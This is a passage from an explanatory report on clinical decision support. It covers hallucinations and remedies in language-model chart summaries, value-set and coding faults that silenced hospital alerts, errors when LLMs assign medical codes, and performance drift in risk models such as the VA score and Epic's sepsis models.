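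A count of hallucinations also leaves out how serious they are. In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) point out that an invented citation and an invented treatment protocol would lead a clinician to do different things. They tested five models on 100 orthodontics questions, 45 of which named something that does not exist, and sorted the errors by severity. A hospital comparing products should also sort errors by severity.

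Published studies give hospitals little help with this. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* cites a review of 30 studies of medical summarisation. Only two of the studies tested a model on data from another institution or group of patients, and only one analysed the risks to patients.

### Better instructions

Changing the instructions is the simplest remedy. In one prompt, Asgari and colleagues told GPT-4 that every decision was a matter of life or death. In a later one, they dropped this warning, gave the note clearer headings, and told the model to mark the status of a problem as unknown if the consultation did not mention it. Over 25 notes, major hallucinations fell from four to one and major omissions from 24 to 10. The fall in hallucinations could easily be chance, but the fall in omissions is less likely to be.

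In another series, the researchers improved the prompts for notes that had to fit a fixed structure. Major omissions fell from 61 to zero, while total hallucinations fell from four to three. The final 25 notes averaged 0.12 hallucinations and 2.2 omissions each, which compares well with an earlier estimate of one error and four omissions per human-written note. But the company tested on the same 25 consultations each time it refined the prompts, so the final version may suit those consultations better than new ones.

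Omar and colleagues added a sentence warning the models that the input might contain errors. The models' average failure rate fell from 66% to 44%, and GPT-4o's fell from 53% to 23%. Setting the temperature to zero made no significant difference. In the later test, a warning cut GPT-5's rate from 65% to 7.67%, which still left about one trap in 13 undetected. A warning might also lead a model to flag genuine but unusual results as possible errors, so a hospital should test the same warning on notes with no errors in them.

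### Retrieval and step-by-step reasoning

Retrieval gives the model passages from the record, which makes it less likely to fill gaps with whatever is typical. Retrieval can also link each statement to its source. *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* describes a tool for heart failure records that answers a fixed list of questions about the disease, then combines the answers into a summary with links to the original documents. In a small pilot, physicians who relied on the summaries often reviewed charts faster without becoming less accurate.

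The fixed questions may matter more than the extra step. Asgari and colleagues also tried extracting facts from each consultation before writing the note, but without a disease-specific list of questions. Compared with writing the note directly, this raised major hallucinations from 4 to 25 and major omissions from 24 to 47. An extra step gives the model another chance to drop or distort something, and the model then writes the note as if the extracted facts were correct. A list of questions reduces that risk because someone has decided in advance what the tool must look for. It doesn't help with anything left off the list, such as a penicillin allergy when the summary is about the patient's heart.

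Evidence is also mixed on step-by-step reasoning, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Kim and colleagues found that it significantly reduced hallucinations in 86.4% of their comparisons. Accuracy for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 87.6% to more than 97%, so its error rate fell by at least three quarters. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (2025) links the method's failures on clinical text to longer chains of reasoning and a weaker connection to the medical concepts in the text. Wrong answers were also associated with abbreviations and numbers, which are common in hospital notes.

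These findings are compatible if reasoning helps more with medical questions than with reading notes. Writing out the dates and comparing them helps a model decide whether a drug could have caused a cough. Copying a potassium result from a note only requires finding the right number, and a long chain of reasoning gives the model more chances to depart from the text. In that case, a hospital would want reasoning switched on for only some of a tool's functions, and it would have to test each function to find out which.

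Some developers divide the task among several language models, called agents. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* reports that this lowered the hallucination rate for stroke treatment from 33.6% to 20.6%, and the omission rate from 38.5% to 24.5%. The improvement is substantial, but the remaining rates are very high for emergency advice.

Ashoo's warning about explanations applies to this written reasoning too. A model can reach the right diagnosis through a false step, or give the same wrong explanation every time. If a tool recommends the right antibiotic for Mrs Hale but justifies it with a test she never had, a check of only its final answers would count this as a success. The false test result might then stay in her notes and affect the next decision.

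### Automatic fact-checking

A fact-checker works much like the Mount Sinai agent, except that it runs before the doctor sees the summary. It splits the draft into individual claims, searches the record for evidence on each, and removes or marks any it cannot support.

Suppose a summary has 60 facts, seven of them unsupported, as in the Mount Sinai average. A hypothetical checker catches 90% of unsupported facts and wrongly flags 3% of supported ones.

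| | Draft with seven unsupported facts | Draft with one unsupported fact |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 6.3 | 0.9 |
| False flags | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 80% | 34% |
| Unsupported facts left | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Chance that at least one is left | 52% | 10% |

The checker removes most errors, but about half of the poorer drafts still contain one, assuming it misses each error independently. Starting with a better model reduces that share to 10%, but it also means that a smaller proportion of flags are correct, just as a sepsis alert has a lower PPV on a general ward. Two of every three flags on the better drafts are false, so doctors may start to ignore them. If the software deletes flagged facts automatically, it will remove more true statements than false ones and turn some hallucinations into omissions.

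In practice the misses may not be independent. If the same language model writes the summary and checks it, it may misread an abbreviation both times. A checker that uses the same search as the summariser may retrieve the same misleading passage about Mrs Hale's sister. A different model with a separate search should catch more of these errors, but would cost more to run.

Checking a summary against the record also cannot reveal errors in the record itself. If a nurse entered a penicillin allergy for the wrong patient, a summary that repeated it would pass the check.

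### Models that decline to answer

Abstention can prevent many hallucinations, and tests of current models show that developers have considerable control over how often a model guesses. The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis reports in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. The firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) gives rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

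These percentages exclude the questions a model got right. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. The one with a rate of 59% would give about 24 wrong answers and decline 16 questions, while the one with a rate of 4% would give about two wrong answers and decline 38. The second is much closer to the strict standard, because its user can see nearly all of its failures.

The test measures recall of facts, and a model that declines to guess at an obscure fact may still misread a chart. But the best models differ greatly in how often they guess on the test, so a hospital should not assume that the most capable model is the safest one for summaries. A vendor that switches its product to a stronger model could even increase the number of hallucinations.

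Asgari and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that hallucinations may be an intrinsic property of all language models. Even if that is correct, a model that must hallucinate on some possible inputs need not do so often on discharge summaries. The limit also applies only to the model, and other software in the product a hospital buys can withhold or replace what the model writes.

A vendor could, for instance, let the model choose passages from a patient's record but show only exact copies of them, each with its date and author. This tool could not invent a sentence, but it could still show a line from last month saying that Mrs Hale takes no blood thinners, written before she began taking one. If a hospital set a limit only on hallucinations, the tool would pass with a perfect score while giving the doctor dangerously outdated information about her treatment.

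## Can codes and concepts be mapped consistently?

Alert rules depend on codes, so a missing, outdated or wrong code can cause a false alert or stop an alert from appearing. Rules don't write text, so they can't invent a stroke the patient never had, as a chart summariser can. Language models can also assign codes, which saves clerical work, but some of the codes they produce don't exist.

### What the codes name

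A doctor knows that "K 3.1", "low potassium" and "hypokalaemia" can all describe the same problem, but a simple rule cannot match them. Standard vocabularies solve this by giving each concept its own code. Four of these vocabularies matter most for CDS in the United States.

| Vocabulary | What it names | Example |
|---|---|---|
| SNOMED CT | Clinical concepts of many kinds, including disorders, findings, procedures and parts of the body | 233604007: pneumonia |
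| LOINC | Laboratory tests and other observations | 2339-0: glucose in blood, measured by mass |
| RxNorm | Drugs, by ingredient, strength and form | 835923: a cyclosporine capsule |
| ICD-10 | Diagnoses, grouped for statistics and billing | J18.9: pneumonia, organism not specified |

Mrs Hale's pneumonia can have a code in two of these vocabularies. Software can attach a SNOMED CT code to a single phrase in a note, while hospital staff choose ICD-10 codes to describe her whole stay.

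### How one code changes an alert

The rule that protects Mrs Hale from taking digoxin with low potassium needs two value sets, a list of digoxin codes and a list of potassium test codes. When her doctor renews the digoxin, the software checks whether the code on the order is in the first list. If it is, the software finds her latest result with a code in the second list and shows a warning if that result is below a limit.

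If the pharmacy gives digoxin a new code and nobody adds it to the first list, no warning appears, just as with the new penicillin tablet. If the laboratory introduces a new potassium test, the rule may use an old result or find none. An extra code can do as much damage. If someone adds urine potassium to the second list, the rule would read an unremarkable urine result of 40 as a blood result. Normal blood potassium is only about 3.5 to 5, so the rule would treat Mrs Hale's potassium as far from low.

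Some lists trigger an alert, while others suppress it by showing that the patient has already had the test or drug. *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018) analysed 68 malfunctions from 14 US sites. These and the nine that Wright and colleagues described in 2022 include examples of every combination.

| | Code missing from the list | Code wrongly on the list |
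|---|---|---|
| List that triggers the alert | **No alert.** Doctors got no reminder to check drug levels in patients on a new brand of carbamazepine | **False alert.** Doctors got reminders to check drug levels in patients using cyclosporine eye drops, which barely enter the blood |
| List that suppresses the alert | **False alert.** Doctors got reminders to order a thyroid test for patients who had just had a new version of it | **No alert.** Doctors got no reminder to help smokers quit if the patient used a nasal spray for dry eyes that contains a stop-smoking drug |

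A hospital therefore can't protect itself by making every list as long as possible. Longer lists prevent some missing alerts and cause others.

### The amiodarone alert

The best-documented coding failure happened at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. Amiodarone treats irregular heart rhythms but often disturbs the thyroid gland, so the hospital used an alert to suggest a thyroid test for patients who had taken the drug for at least a year and had no thyroid result from the past year.

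In November 2009, the record system's internal code for amiodarone changed from 40 to 7099, but nobody updated the alert, which kept searching for code 40. Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, explain why the effect was hard to see. Patients already on the drug kept the old code in their records, so their doctors still got reminders. New patients had the new code, but the alert would not have applied to them until they had taken the drug for a year, so nothing visible changed during that year. The number of alerts then fell slowly as some patients stopped taking amiodarone and others started.

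One of the researchers found the fault by chance in February 2013, while demonstrating the record system for another study. He chose the amiodarone alert as an example, and it did not appear for several test patients who should have triggered it. The hospital fixed the alert the next day, more than three years after the code changed.

A linear model fitted to the periods when the alert worked, allowing for growth over time and quieter weekends, predicted 33,293 alerts during the fault. Only 23,519 appeared, leaving an estimated 9,774 missing, or 29% of the expected number. The number of affected patients was lower, because the same alert can appear several times for one patient. The estimate also doesn't measure missed thyroid tests, since some doctors probably ordered the test without a reminder.

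A doctor at the hospital had little chance of noticing, because she would still have seen the reminder for her long-standing patients and would have had reason to think it was working.

### Three more faults at the same hospital

The researchers then plotted how often each of the hospital's 201 active alerts had appeared over time. They describe three more malfunctions, two of which users had already reported.

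| Alert | Cause | Estimated effect | Did users report it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for patients on amiodarone | New drug code | 9,774 missing alerts | No |
| Lead test for two-year-olds | Mistaken edit to the rule | 176,708 missing alerts in 850 days | No |
| Reminders throughout the system | Software upgrade | 859,182 extra alerts within days | Yes, immediately |
| Antiplatelet drugs, such as aspirin, for heart disease | Failure of an outside drug classification service | 69,592 extra alerts in 19 days | Yes, almost immediately |

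Massachusetts law requires regular lead tests for children. Someone had added two conditions to the reminder for two-year-olds, one about the child's sex and one about smoking, without specifying which answers would count. The software treated both empty conditions as false, so the reminder never appeared. The reminders for children aged one, three and four still worked. Someone later removed the conditions. Staff had recorded neither change in the log they were supposed to keep, and the researchers had to restore old backup tapes to find out what had happened.

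The upgrade included a minor code cleanup that was not supposed to affect reminders, but it led the system to recommend mammograms and cervical smears for a healthy two-month-old boy. In the last case, a server restart caused the outside service to report that no drug was an antiplatelet, so the alert appeared for every patient with coronary artery disease, including those already taking aspirin.

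The upgrade was the worst of the four faults by number of alerts, but most of its errors were easy to recognize. A doctor who sees a mammogram reminder for a baby boy knows to ignore it. The two faults that removed alerts lasted for years because users saw nothing to report. Only the amiodarone and antiplatelet faults involved codes or drug classes, so perfect mapping would not have restored the lead reminder.

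### How common these faults are

Brigham and Women's had built its own record system, so its problems might have been unusual. The researchers therefore surveyed chief medical information officers, the doctors who oversee clinical software, through a professional mailing list. Of the 29 who replied, 27 had experienced at least one malfunction and 19 saw malfunctions at least once a year. Eighteen named changes to codes or data fields as a cause. None was totally confident that their hospital could catch every malfunction before it reached users.

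People who had dealt with malfunctions may have been more likely to answer, so the survey cannot show how many hospitals have them. But respondents could only report the faults they knew about, so someone at a hospital with a fault like the amiodarone one might have answered "never".

The 68 later cases came from both commercial and home-built systems. Wright and colleagues attributed ten to new codes that nobody had added to a rule and six to new values or units for an existing code. At least these 16 cases involved coding problems, but some faults in other categories also involved incomplete lists. For example, an expert who designed a rule for all heparins, a family of blood thinners, listed only one type.

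As described earlier, laboratories warn doctors when burst blood cells may have raised a potassium reading. But if the result field contains "specimen hemolyzed" instead of a number, a rule designed for numbers may malfunction, which can disable the software that checks the doctor's prescription.

Users discovered 37 of the 68 faults. In 33 cases an alert appeared when it should not have, and in 18 it failed to appear when it should have. Missing alerts are probably more common than these figures suggest, since users are less likely to notice them. In one case, an outside service that checked imaging orders stopped returning results for four days and nobody complained. The hospital found out only because automatic monitoring detected that the alert had dropped from more than 1,000 appearances a day to none. A slow decline like that of the amiodarone alert would be harder to detect this way.

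### Eye drops, sprays and injections

The nine malfunctions from 2022 all involved the route by which a patient takes a drug. Timolol eye drops treat glaucoma, but timolol is a beta-blocker, a type of drug that doctors also use for heart disease. Several organisations had an alert that recommended a beta-blocker for certain heart patients who were not taking one. Their lists of beta-blockers included the eye drops, so the alert did not appear for patients whose only beta-blocker was timolol eye drops.

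One cause is how hospitals build value sets. If a hospital lists each product separately, someone has to add every new one, which is how the new carbamazepine brand was missed. Listing the ingredient instead automatically includes every product that contains it, even those that should be excluded. That happened after US regulators approved the nasal spray for dry eyes in 2021. One of the researchers discovered the error because he saw a Facebook advertisement for the spray and checked his hospital's lists.

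Restricting every rule by route would create other errors. One organisation had set its duplicate-drug alerts to ignore pairs with different routes, which makes sense for an antifungal shampoo and tablet. But this setting also suppressed the alert when a patient taking one blood thinner by mouth received another by injection. If Mrs Hale's hospital used the same setting, a doctor who did not know about her new blood thinner could order heparin injections without seeing a warning.

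Most of these errors can be prevented, but only with continuous work. Wright and colleagues recommend an automatic job that tells staff about each new drug and marks new routes for existing ones. They also suggest searching for lists that contain both a swallowed or injected form of a drug and a form that acts locally, since such lists are often wrong. In the 2016 paper, Wright and colleagues recommend testing rules, including those nobody meant to alter, in the live system after every related change. Test patients revealed the amiodarone fault by accident, and a hospital could run similar test patients through its most important alerts every night.

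### Errors in laboratory codes

Laboratory tests are hard to map because a LOINC code combines six attributes: the substance, the property measured (such as mass or number of molecules), the timing, the specimen, the type of result and sometimes the method. *Harmonizing Logical Observation Identifiers Names and Codes (LOINC) Codes and Units* notes that records rarely contain all of these in one place. A test may be named just "glucose", with the unit in one field and the specimen in another.

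McDonald, Baik and colleagues (2022), in *Mis-mappings between a producer's quantitative test codes and LOINC codes*, checked 179.5 million results from 3,029 numerical tests in PCORnet, a US research network. They found that 4.6% of the results, or about 8.3 million, had the wrong LOINC code. The error rate was 0.4% for chemistry tests and 7.5% for blood cell and clotting tests.

About half of the errors concerned the property, and these can be serious if a rule ignores units. For example, a normal blood glucose of 5 millimoles per litre equals 90 milligrams per decilitre. If the code wrongly indicates milligrams per decilitre, a rule could treat the 5 as a life-threateningly low result.

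An automatic check reduced the error rate to 0.1% by looking for contradictions between the LOINC code and other information about the test, such as its specimen or method. A code for a mass, for example, does not fit a result in millimoles. This reduction is the strongest evidence that software can control mapping errors, though the remaining 0.1% amounts to about 180,000 results. The overall rate depends mostly on common tests, so a rare test could be wrong every time and hardly affect it. McDonald and colleagues covered only numerical results, and the check might find fewer errors in another network's data.

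Two hospitals can also code the same test differently without either being wrong. *Encoding laboratory testing data* compared the codes used at five medical centres with those recommended by the test manufacturers and found that they differed for 136 of 331 tests (41%). According to APHL's *LIDR White Paper*, the manufacturers' codes were often more specific, and the study did not assess which codes were correct. Such differences still matter for CDS because a rule that lists only the specific code will miss results filed under the general one.

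Test results may not be comparable even when they are correctly mapped to the same code. *Analysis of laboratory data transmission between two healthcare institutions* reports strikingly different values for six tests that appropriately shared LOINC codes, because the manufacturers had not calibrated them to a common standard. A threshold chosen at one hospital may therefore be wrong at the other, even if both have mapped their tests correctly.

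### Language models that assign codes

A conventional coding program chooses from a fixed list, so it cannot produce a code that isn't on the list. A language model writes a code piece by piece, the same way it writes a sentence, so it may produce one that looks real but doesn't exist.

*Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (Born, Kambhatla and colleagues, 2026) tested how well Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, all since overtaken by newer models, assign SNOMED CT codes to medical phrases. The study used 272 hospital discharge summaries, with 68 set aside for testing. When the models worked from memory, 11% to 19% of the codes they produced did not exist in the US edition of SNOMED CT.

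Abbreviations for routine blood tests caused many of these errors. GPT-5.2 sometimes gave LOINC codes instead, despite its instructions. For MCV, the average size of red blood cells, it once gave the LOINC code for the largest dimension of a tumour.

The researchers also tried retrieval. Software found the five SNOMED CT entries whose names were most similar to each phrase, and the model chose among them. GPT-5.2 then produced no nonexistent codes, and the two Claude models produced one each. But far fewer of the links were correct, as measured by the F1 score:

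F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the model's links that are correct, and recall is the share of all correct links that the model finds. For Claude Opus 4.6, retrieval reduced precision from 68% to 20% and recall from 55% to 25%, so its F1 score fell from 61% to 23%. The three models' F1 scores ranged from 44% to 61% without retrieval and from 19% to 23% with it. A model cannot choose the right entry if the search has not found it, and the researchers did not try to optimise the search.

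Another of their measures compares the stretches of text that the model and the reference answers assign to each concept. Scores on this measure were 12% to 15% with retrieval and 5% to 9% without it. When the researchers gave partial credit for codes with similar meanings, the scores were 41% to 45% with retrieval and 17% to 27% without, so many of the wrong codes were probably close to the right ones. Whether a close code is good enough depends on the rule that uses it.

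Some codes were real but unsuitable. Without retrieval, about 4% of the distinct codes each model produced were retired, compared with less than 1% with retrieval. The models also mixed codes from different national and organisational editions, including those of Britain's National Health Service and Kaiser Permanente, a US health care company. A US hospital's value set may not contain a British code, even if the code's meaning is exactly right. This problem is not limited to language models, since an Amazon coding tool that never invented codes also mixed 14 editions.

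Born and colleagues work for Emtelligent, which sells a rival coding product. They used an Emtelligent engine to re-annotate the test data and another language model to remove labels that looked wrong. They acknowledge that this favours their product, which had an F1 score of 90%. That score can't be fairly compared with the other models' scores, and the accuracy figures for those models depend partly on Emtelligent's labelling choices. The figures for nonexistent codes are more reliable, because anyone can check whether a code is in the US edition.

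### Real codes for the wrong concept

Nonexistent codes are fairly easy to catch. The last digit of a SNOMED CT code is a check digit, which software calculates from the others. Most of the malformed codes in the test failed this check. Looking up each code in the current edition would catch the rest, along with retired codes.

A lookup does not catch a real code for the wrong concept, and the models made this mistake more often. In one part of the test, the researchers told the models which phrases to code. Their results imply the following numbers for every 100 codes:

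| Model | Nonexistent | Real but wrong | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 | 41 | 45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19 | 42 | 39 |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 56 | 30 |

If a hospital used Claude Opus 4.6 in this way and rejected every nonexistent code, 86 codes would remain, and 41 of them, nearly half, would be wrong according to Emtelligent's labels. The hospital could still truthfully report that it had no invented codes.

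Suppose a model reads in an old letter that Mrs Hale is allergic to penicillin. If it produces a nonexistent code, the software can reject the entry and ask a nurse to enter the right one. But if it produces the code for penicillamine, an arthritis drug with a similar name, the software accepts the entry because the code exists. The allergy rule then finds no penicillin allergy and lets the doctor order amoxicillin without a warning. Her allergy list also looks complete, so nobody has a reason to ask her family.

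Real but wrong codes are therefore more dangerous. A careful reader might spot the mistake if the name "penicillamine" were displayed next to the original sentence, but a rule that runs in the background shows neither. Checks for contradictions, like the one McDonald and colleagues used, can catch some wrong codes for laboratory tests because each result has a unit and a specimen, but a phrase in a letter usually offers less to check against.

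### Reviewing each term once

Language models are more dependable when they suggest codes and people make the final choice. *Development and Evaluation of SNOMED CT Automated Mapping Tool* (Park, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tests such a tool on diagnosis and surgical procedure lists from nine South Korean university hospitals in four networks. GPT-4o translates Korean terms into English, and the tool then searches for SNOMED CT entries with the same or similar wording. Several of the researchers work for Kakao Healthcare, which built the tool.

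Park and colleagues report that the right code was among the tool's first five suggestions for 92.6% of diagnoses. This is useful to someone choosing from a list, but an automatic system would have to take the first suggestion, which was correct for 68% to 73% of diagnoses, depending on the network. When the tool could also use mappings that other hospitals had confirmed, the range rose to 73% to 97%. The two networks at 97% probably shared record systems with others, so the tool could look up most of their terms. The researchers conclude that human review remains indispensable.

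Review is practical here because each term needs it only once. With the tool, the average time to map a term fell from 10 minutes to 2.4. One of the four networks had 24,554 diagnosis terms, which would take about 980 hours at that speed, and the network could then use the table for every patient. By contrast, the summaries in Emtelligent's test set contained an average of about 354 coded phrases each. At the same speed, a hospital that produced 200 such summaries a day would need more than 2,800 hours each day to review about 70,800 codes.

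This favours having a model find the relevant phrase and ordinary software look up its code in a reviewed table. Park, Chen and Dettmers (2026), in *Synthetic Hospital*, used a similar method to create fictional patient records for testing AI. They had a language model extract diagnoses and findings from medical exam questions, but treated the codes it proposed only as candidates and used fixed procedures to match each concept to the standard vocabularies.

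A mistake in a reviewed table affects every patient with that term, so staff should spend most of their time on terms that control serious warnings, such as drug allergies. They also have to review the table again when the vocabularies change. When Taiwanese laboratories moved from LOINC version 2.50 to 2.64, several of their codes were affected, according to *Logical Observation Identifiers Names and Codes (LOINC®) Applied to Microbiology*. Kakao Healthcare checks for changes to SNOMED CT's rules every month but updates its own edition only once a year, so some of its entries could be months out of date.

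## How far performance drifts after deployment, and who notices

A risk model can go out of date even when its codes and software stay the same, because patients and their treatment change. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* argues that every prediction model has an expiry date, which is usually unstated. Performance has changed within weeks for some models and held steady for years for others.

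### Four sources of drift

Drift can result from changes in the patients, in how often they fall ill, in what a given reading means, or in the software. The table gives an example of each for Mrs Hale's sepsis model.

| What changes | Example | Earliest sign |
|---|---|---|
| Patient mix | The hospital opens a cancer unit, and many of its patients have abnormal blood counts without sepsis | The model's inputs look different |
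| Outcome rate | In a mild winter, fewer patients arrive with sepsis | Fewer flags turn out to be right |
| Link between inputs and outcome | Doctors start giving antibiotics sooner, so the same temperature and heart rate now carry a lower risk | Predicted and observed risks move apart |
| Software | The vendor replaces the model | The same patient gets a different score |

A hospital can look for the first and last signs immediately, but it can see the other two only once it knows which patients developed sepsis. Several causes often occur together, and a pandemic can bring the first three at once. Software changes also include new drug codes, like the one that stopped the amiodarone alert from firing.

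### Five years of scores for US veterans

The most detailed evidence on gradual drift comes from the US Veterans Health Administration (VA). Its Care Assessment Needs score estimates a veteran's chance of being hospitalized or dying within 90 days. The VA ranks more than five million veterans by this risk, and several of its offices treat the top tenth as high-risk.

*Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) compares 27.8 million risk scores for veterans with what happened to them afterwards. It uses one score per veteran from each December from 2016 to 2020. The VA deployed this version of the model in January 2019, so the scores for earlier years were recalculated for the study.

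PPV fell from 18.3% to 14.3%. The false positive rate, the share of veterans without the outcome whom the tool flagged, rose from 8.5% to 8.8%. Given the number of veterans in 2020, that rise meant 18,288 more false positives, an increase of about 4%, bringing the year's total to about 470,000. The researchers found no significant drift on any measure between the 2016 and 2018 scores.

Their yearly figures show where the drop in PPV came from. For every 10,000 veterans, they imply:

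| | 2016 scores | 2020 scores |
|---|---|---|
| Entered hospital or died within 90 days | 376 | 297 |
| Flagged as high-risk | 999 | 999 |
| Correct flags | 182 | 142 |
| False flags | 817 | 857 |
| Share of cases found | 48% | 48% |
| PPV | 18% | 14% |

The tool found the same share of cases in both years, but there were fewer cases to find. Because it always flags a tenth of veterans, false flags took the place of the missing correct ones. The calculation is:

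PPV = share of cases found × outcome rate ÷ share of patients flagged

For 2016 this gives a PPV of 0.484 × 3.76% ÷ 9.99%, or 18.2%. If only the outcome rate changes, to 2.97%, the PPV falls to 14.4%, almost exactly what Kolla and colleagues report for 2020. The same arithmetic accounts for roughly 17,000 of the 18,288 extra false positives.

A tool can therefore become less useful without its model getting worse at ranking patients. The VA could respond by flagging fewer veterans. Recalibration, which adjusts the predicted risks but keeps patients in the same order, would not help by itself, because the same tenth of patients would still rank highest.

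The risk estimates did get worse. The average predicted risk was 3.7% in both 2016 and 2020, but the share of veterans who were admitted to hospital or died fell from 3.8% to 3.0%, so by 2020 the model overstated the average risk by about a quarter. Kolla and colleagues found poor calibration among the veterans with the highest predicted risks, whose care is most likely to depend on the score.

The study links the drift to the COVID-19 pandemic, when veterans made fewer office visits and used telehealth more. Nineteen of the model's inputs shifted noticeably. However, a version of the model without the most affected inputs drifted just as much, as one would expect if a change in the outcome rate was the main cause.

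The pandemic also only partly fits the timing of the decline. PPV had already fallen to 15.7% for the December 2019 scores. The 90-day period following those scores ended around March 2020, when the pandemic was only beginning to disrupt American hospitals. About two thirds of the fall had happened by then, so something else may have contributed.

### Why nobody on the ward would have noticed

Among 50 flagged veterans in one nurse's care, about nine would be hospitalized or die within 90 days at the 2016 rate, and about seven at the 2020 rate. Even if the nurse kept count, she could not tell that difference from chance.

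A manager who relied on summary figures might also have missed the drift. Several VA offices track the share of high-risk veterans who receive a palliative care visit, which barely changed, from 2.9% in 2018 to 2.8% in 2020. But among the veterans who received a visit, the share of false positives rose from 61% to 69%. False positives here are veterans who stayed alive and out of hospital for 90 days, but some may still have needed the visit, and it may have helped keep them out of hospital.

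In Becker's Hospital Review's *AI brings new risk to clinical decision support tools, quality leader warns*, Gena Lawday, chief quality officer of UVA Community Health in Virginia, expects clinicians to see a gradual decline in reliability rather than a clear failure. She worries that this decline will lead to missed patient deterioration and unnecessary tests.

### The first Epic sepsis model

Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss.

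*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in 2021, found an AUC of only 0.63 in 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%). Only about 12% of the patients with an alert had sepsis. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies with more than 900,000 patients and found an AUC of 0.65.

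Part of the gap came from different definitions. *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*, a summary by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, explains that Epic had defined sepsis by the treatment patients received, while the Michigan researchers used criteria from two federal health agencies. Neither the difference in definitions nor the low AUC was drift. By Michigan's definition, the model performed poorly within a year or so of its release, so monitoring only for changes since launch could have missed the problem.

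Sepsis alerts rose suddenly in the spring of 2020. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, compared the weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients who triggered an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%. Total alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363 a day, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients.

Cancelled operations explain some of the rise in the share of patients who triggered alerts, because they removed many of the healthier patients. If none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, the share would have risen to 14% without any extra alerts. The rest of the rise came from extra alerts among the patients who remained. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so many of the new alerts may have been correct. But hospitals had designed their responses for bacterial sepsis,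 and those responses may not have suited patients with COVID-19.

Nurses at the University of Michigan quickly noticed this drift and complained about the number of alerts. The hospital paused the alerts within about four weeks of admitting its first COVID-19 patient.

### Its replacement

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It uses a different statistical method, and each hospital can fit it to its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The study set each version's score threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

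| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, lowest to highest site | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| PPV, lowest to highest site | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The new version did better at every site, though at least 74% of its flags were still false. It also gives no reliable score in the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet. At the University of Michigan, researchers had to leave out 30% of sepsis cases for this reason.

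The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases varied widely between hospitals. It was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, and no error message would have appeared. A hospital that changes versions therefore has to choose its threshold again, using its own patients.

By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version. More than 100 organisations still used the first, even though criticism of its accuracy had been in print for four years and its maker offered a better model.

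Short-term results for the new version are reassuring about drift. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran it on 198,494 visits at Mass General Brigham in Boston without showing clinicians the scores. They detected no drift over almost six months. They had trained the model on patients from the first half of 2023 and tested it in 2024, so its performance also held up across a gap of about a year. Their weekly checks covered ranking and precision but not calibration.

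The Boston study also shows how a hospital could mistake a change in its definition of sepsis for drift. The same scores had an AUC of 0.85 under one standard definition and 0.94 under another. A hospital that switched definitions could see its measured AUC jump even though the model and the patients were the same.

### What retraining can fix

Retraining means fitting a model again to data from newer patients. In *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested how often retraining is worthwhile. Their model predicts whether a child arriving at the emergency department of Perth Children's Hospital in Australia will need to be admitted. They replayed five years of real visits and compared nine retraining schedules with a model that never changed.

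One of their measures was the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and what happened:

Brier score = average of (predicted probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the hospital admits the child and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. About 20% of the children needed admission, so a model that gave every child a 20% chance would score about 0.16.

| Over five years | Retrained weekly | Never retrained |
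|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.113 | 0.123 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.031 | 0.052 |
| AUC | 0.843 | 0.822 |
| Average error in beds needed per day | 2.6 | 7.7 |

The unchanged model did only slightly worse in the first three rows, but its bed forecasts were three times as far off. By 2024 they were off by an average of 10.6 beds a day, equal to more than a quarter of the roughly 38 children admitted daily, while the weekly model was off by fewer than two.

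A model that understates each child's chance of admission by five percentage points is only slightly wrong about any one child, but across 187 children a day it forecasts about nine beds too few. The model that was left unchanged increasingly underestimated admissions after 2022, when COVID-19 cases peaked in Western Australia. A model retrained every three years ranked children as well as one retrained weekly, with an AUC of 0.843, but its bed forecasts were off by more than twice as much. A hospital that tracked only the AUC would have missed this larger error.

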